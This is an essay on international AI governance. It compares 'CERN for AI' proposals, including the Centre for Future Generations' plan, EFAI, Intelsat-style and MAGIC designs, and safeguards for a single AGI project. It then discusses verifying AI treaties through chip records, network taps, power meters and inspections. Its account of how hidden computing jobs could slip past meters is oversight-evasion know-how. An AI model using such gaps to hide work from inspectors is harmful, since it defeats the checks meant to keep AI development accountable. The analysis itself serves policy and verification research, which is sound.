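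Verification would matter more if governments ever agreed to limit AI, but the technology isn't ready. Bucknall and colleagues write that methods for proving a system meets a specification are inadequate for language models, and that hardware for verifying computing use is still at an early stage. Rivals could develop these tools together in public and pay outsiders to look for hidden flaws. Each side would then have more reason to trust the tools than if the other had built them alone.

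## Proposals for a joint international AGI project

The institutes in the testing network compare their findings about models that companies have built. Some people want countries to go further and build advanced AI together. They often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, but they mean different things by it. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, counted 14 proposals and three existing projects under that label. Some would test other people's models, some would give European scientists more computing power, and some would build frontier models.

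### How CERN works

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. Europe's physicists were leaving for the United States, and no European country could afford to rival the Americans or the Soviet Union alone. The founders signed a treaty under which each member pays roughly in proportion to its national income. Each member also sends two delegates to a council, one for its government and one for its scientists, and every country has one vote.

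Member states' contributions to CERN pay for particle accelerators that are too expensive for any one member, and nearly all of them are near Geneva. Most of the physicists who use them work for universities in their own countries and visit temporarily. CERN's founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to make its results generally available. CERN also gave away the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there in 1989 to help physicists in different countries share information.

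Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that wants an institution like CERN for AI. They attribute CERN's success to six features: a treaty, purely public funding, a council that mixes scientists with politicians, stable long-term money, a single site, and visiting scientists who take what they learn home. The list is plausible, but it is based on one success. ITER, a fusion reactor that Europe, the United States, China, Russia and others are building in France, also has a treaty, public money and one site. Its members signed the treaty in 2006 and hoped to start the machine in 2016, but they now expect research to begin in 2034.

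### What carries over to AI

Cost sharing is the part of CERN's model that best suits AI, since a frontier computing cluster, like an accelerator, costs more than most countries will spend alone. An AI project has less need for a single site, because fast cables can link chips in several places. Its equipment would also go out of date much sooner. CERN has used the tunnel of its largest accelerator since 1989, whereas AI chips last about four years, according to *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). Member countries would therefore soon have to pay to re-equip a joint AI laboratory.

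CERN's members lose little by publishing because they can't sell discoveries like the Higgs boson, a particle its physicists found in 2012. AGI would be worth enormous sums, so the members of a joint project would have to settle who owned it and who could sell it. When CERN was founded in 1954, no company was building giant accelerators, but a new AI laboratory would start behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies, and would have to compete with them for staff.

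CERN's requirement to publish its results is the part of its model least suited to a joint AGI project, because criminals can misuse a frontier model's weights in a way they can't misuse a measurement of the Higgs boson. A joint project could still publish safety methods, failed experiments and weaker models.

### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has drawn up a detailed European version. The proposed laboratory would "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and develop useful applications. The centre's *CERN for AI* proposes a budget of €35 billion over three years, and the later blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues gives a range of €30 to €35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centres.

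The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on no more than five linked campuses. Each of the EU's existing AI Factories could spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000. At that price, 200,000 would cost €16 billion, and replacing them every four years would cost €4 billion a year, more than twice CERN's annual budget.

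Petropoulos and colleagues propose running the Centre more like the military agency DARPA than like CERN. Each programme's director would spend three months refining the plan and defending it to outside experts, then have wide freedom to hire people and allocate money for five to seven years. The Centre would accept a success rate of about one programme in ten. To keep quick applications from taking all the resources, at least a quarter would go to basic research, such as ways to understand what happens inside a neural network.

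Member countries would control the laboratory through a board of political representatives. Each country's share of the votes would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a large majority. With a two-thirds threshold, for example, a country with 34 per cent of the votes could block any major decision. Two boards of independent experts would advise the representatives and audit the laboratory, and an executive director would run it from day to day. Companies could advise but not vote.

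EU countries and their close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada, could be full members. Other countries could pay less for partial membership, which would give them access to less sensitive work but no vote. The members could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission.

The laboratory would release its models' weights at first. Once its models became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to vetted companies, and for the most dangerous models it would keep the weights and sell access. In-house teams would do sensitive research in secure buildings, and universities and companies around Europe would do much of the rest.

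The laboratory would therefore be most open while its models were weakest, and become less open as it approached AGI. This order makes sense as protection against misuse, but the governments deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release would also benefit from fees if it stayed closed. To make their decisions credible, they could publish the experts' advice or let an outside institute repeat the tests.

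### What Europe has set up

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since likened both its programme of research grants for AI in science and its plan for computing "gigafactories" to a CERN for AI. EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports that the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories in July 2026.

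Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words", because neither initiative creates an independent research institution. The criticism is fair, since the €30 billion for the gigafactories buys computing capacity in several places, with no common research programme or scientific leadership. The sum is about what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for its laboratory.

The science strategy has produced an even looser arrangement called RAISE, which the Commission launched in October 2026. Through it, companies and foundations promise researchers computing time, models, data or training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first contributors. These gifts may be useful, but donors decide what to offer. The Centre for Future Generations'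 *Raise the bar* objects to developing AI separately for each field, since general models already beat specialised ones at finding software bugs, translating and diagnosing illness.

A closer match is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory that promises to practise open science. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced it on 2 December 2026. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the European Commission. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of its work.

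| | CERN | The Centre's plan | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty | An EU partnership called a Joint Undertaking | A European consortium, awaiting approval |
| Money | Member states | Public and private | More than €1 billion to start; companies have promised €800 million |
| Initial commitment | At least seven years | Three years | Five years |
| Equipment | Its own accelerators | About 200,000 superchips of its own | Time on members' public computers |
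| Results | Published | Open unless too dangerous | Based on open science |

The seven countries plan to give EFAI 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. This would be enough to train the Swiss model Apertus about 16 times a year. EFAI would have about 3 per cent as many chips as the Centre, whose 200,000 superchips contain two AI chips each.

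EFAI therefore can't match the frontier companies by training similar models at a similar scale. Its founders want it to explore ideas beyond large language models, especially those that are too long-term for private investors and need too much computing power for universities. This is a sensible use of a limited budget. Google's researchers needed only eight chips to show that the transformer worked, though a successor's advantages might appear only at a much larger scale.

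Hoos and Irgens were criticising the gigafactories and the science programme, not EFAI. EFAI answers part of their complaint because it is an actual laboratory backed by several countries. But it does not meet their requirement of purely public funding, and its private partners have commercial interests, since AMD makes AI chips and Schwarz Digits rents out computers. The Centre's own plan also falls short of the CERN model. Petropoulos and colleagues rejected a treaty because it would take too long to negotiate, and pointed out that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, was running ten months after the Commission proposed it. They were probably right about the speed, but a government can abandon such a partnership more easily than a treaty.

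### Designs beyond Europe

Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, proposed a more global version of such a project in December 2024. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian AI effort, possibly spread over several sites, and run it in the interest of the whole world. Because leading companies would take part, the project could start from the most advanced AI available. However, those companies would have to give up their lead, and Brundage left many details open.

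Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, think CERN is the wrong model because people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. In 2025 they suggested learning from Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to build and own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested in it, earned a return and voted in proportion to their shares.

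Comsat, an American company, began with 61 per cent of the votes in Intelsat. Western European countries had 30.5 per cent, and Australia, Canada and Japan had 8.5 per cent together. Important decisions required at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held. The Americans could therefore block any such decision, but they needed some European votes to pass one, even with the support of Australia, Canada and Japan. The American share fell as more countries joined, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

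The arrangement gave the United States a global network that included its allies, who got a service they couldn't yet have built themselves. It is good evidence that friendly countries will share a valuable technology with a dominant partner. It is weaker evidence about rivals, since the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the most restrictive design in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from doing so, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. MAGIC would be highly secure and share the benefits of its work among its member countries.

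| Design | Members | Owners | Who decides | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Centre's plan | European countries and close partners | A public body with private partners | Countries, with votes partly based on investment | Research and weights, unless too dangerous |
| Brundage | Many countries and companies | A pooled civilian project | Unsettled | Benefits for the world as a whole |
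| Intelsat model | The United States and its allies at first | Investors from the member countries | Members, in proportion to investment | Services to buy |
| MAGIC | Every country that signs | The members together | The members together | Safe products, but no right to build AGI |

A project with a monopoly can't be as open as CERN. If MAGIC published its training methods, anyone with enough chips could use them to break the ban, so it would have to keep them secret even from many of its members' scientists. An Intelsat for AI would also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because its investors would expect a return. EFAI can promise open science partly because it has no monopoly to protect and no frontier model that could leak.

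### One project with no rival to check it

A single AGI project would remove the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, but it would give whoever controlled it extraordinary power. Its mistakes could also go unnoticed. DeepMind corrected OpenAI's scaling law, and Epoch AI then corrected DeepMind's, but neither correction would have been likely under a secret monopoly.

One reply is to divide power within the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests safeguards for a project run by the American government alone, and several of them would suit an international one. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to stop a new model's training. Staff would report dangerous abilities at regular intervals and each time the project scaled up its training by a certain amount. Employees who disagreed with a decision could stay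 anonymous by having someone else argue their case, and the project would have to resolve the dispute instead of just recording it.

Another safeguard comes from CERN, where two separate teams, ATLAS and CMS, each found the Higgs boson using different detectors on the same accelerator. An AGI project could likewise have two teams develop safety tests separately and compare results only at the end. This would catch many technical errors but do less to prevent abuse of power, since both teams would depend on the same governments for money. A board with members from several countries would be harder for one government to capture, but if those governments agreed to misuse the system, people elsewhere would have no competing system to turn to.

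### Whether states would share it

The country in the lead has the least reason to pool its technology. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of building AGI first on its own, and that a race carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the winner takes all the benefits, going alone is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the United States. A joint project that gives it 60 per cent of the benefits, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, is worth 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, so joining is slightly better. If the United States puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, going alone is worth 0.64 and it stays out.

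Real governments would also care about many other things, such as military power and domestic jobs. American policy so far does not suggest much interest in sharing. In 2024, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied even to allies' citizens.

American allies have bargaining power because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips need. These countries could offer secure supplies in return for votes and access, which makes an allied project modelled on Intelsat more plausible than a project with China. China has put its diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated aims don't include building AGI jointly. A project of American allies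 might speed up the race with China if each side saw it as a bid for dominance.

### Inspection before construction

Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe see a CERN for AI as a distraction. Unless companies paused, a new public laboratory would probably trail them for years, and if it caught up, it would be another competitor. Merging the existing companies would avoid this but looks politically impossible. These critics would start with a treaty that forbids the most dangerous activities, then set up an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for a body similar to the IAEA.

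Companies would give up less under inspection than under a joint laboratory, because they could keep their models and profits if they followed the rules. Inspection also suits the immediate danger better, since a laboratory might take years to produce anything. But inspectors need something definite to measure. The IAEA can weigh uranium, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system will stay under control. A joint laboratory could help develop one. Governments could also do both, and a project like MAGIC would depend on inspection anyway, because its members would need to know that nobody else was secretly building AGI.

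Before 1991, IAEA inspectors missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq while they were inspecting the sites and material the country had declared. Inspectors of AI would likewise have to check what a country declares and find what it hides.

### What verification would require

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a proposal mainly from RAND, describes four checks that inspectors would need to make. For declared work, they would confirm that a model came from the training a country described, and that it had the properties or test results the country claimed. They would also account for all the computing done in known data centres and make sure that there were no hidden ones. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so all four would have to be reliable.

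Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence. Each layer, if fully developed, could support all four checks.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of the programs they run | Inspectors must trust the chips, and may need to replace old ones |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
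| Power meters and other sensors | Meters estimate the total work, and inspectors rerun samples of it on secure computers | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations in confidence | A few loyal people may keep a secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Countries collect evidence themselves | Other countries can't easily check it |

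Suppose a company has 10,000 chips in a data centre for 120 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours, and declares that it used 27.4 million of them. If power meters are accurate only to within 5 per cent, inspectors can't tell whether the other 1.4 million were idle time or a secret job. Ai2 used about that many to train Olmo 3. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. This would cover training a frontier model but might miss somebody running a stolen copy of one on a few machines.

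Several imperfect layers can still deter cheating. If each of the six had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. But the layers may fail together. A government that frightened its engineers into silence could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If those two layers exposed nothing, the chance would fall to about 76 per cent.

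Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Inspectors could also steal trade secrets or give one government too much information about the others, so the proposal relies on devices that both sides have examined and that reveal only whether a country has followed the rules. Verifying compliance would not show whether the rules would make AI safe.

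The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the Americans would not ratify it because they doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The Americans preferred to time how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb, while the Soviets preferred to measure the tremors from far away, which did not require foreigners at the test site.

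In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods on real explosions. Soviet scientists took measurements at an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists did the same at a Soviet test in Kazakhstan in September. Each side saw the other's equipment at work and learned to use it without exposing the bomb's design. The two governments then agreed on detailed verification rules, and the treaty took effect in December 1990.

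American and Chinese engineers could try something similar with AI. Each country could train a harmless model in a data centre of its choice while visitors used meters and network taps to estimate the amount of computing. In some trials the hosts could secretly run a second job to see whether the visitors noticed. This would be harder than measuring an explosion, which is brief and can't be disguised as something else. The visitors might also learn about the chips or the network, so both countries would do better to begin with old equipment.

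The test treaty took 16 years to come into force, and negotiators working on AI are unlikely to have that long. Engineers could start these trials before governments agree on any limits, because neither country would have to give up anything to take part.
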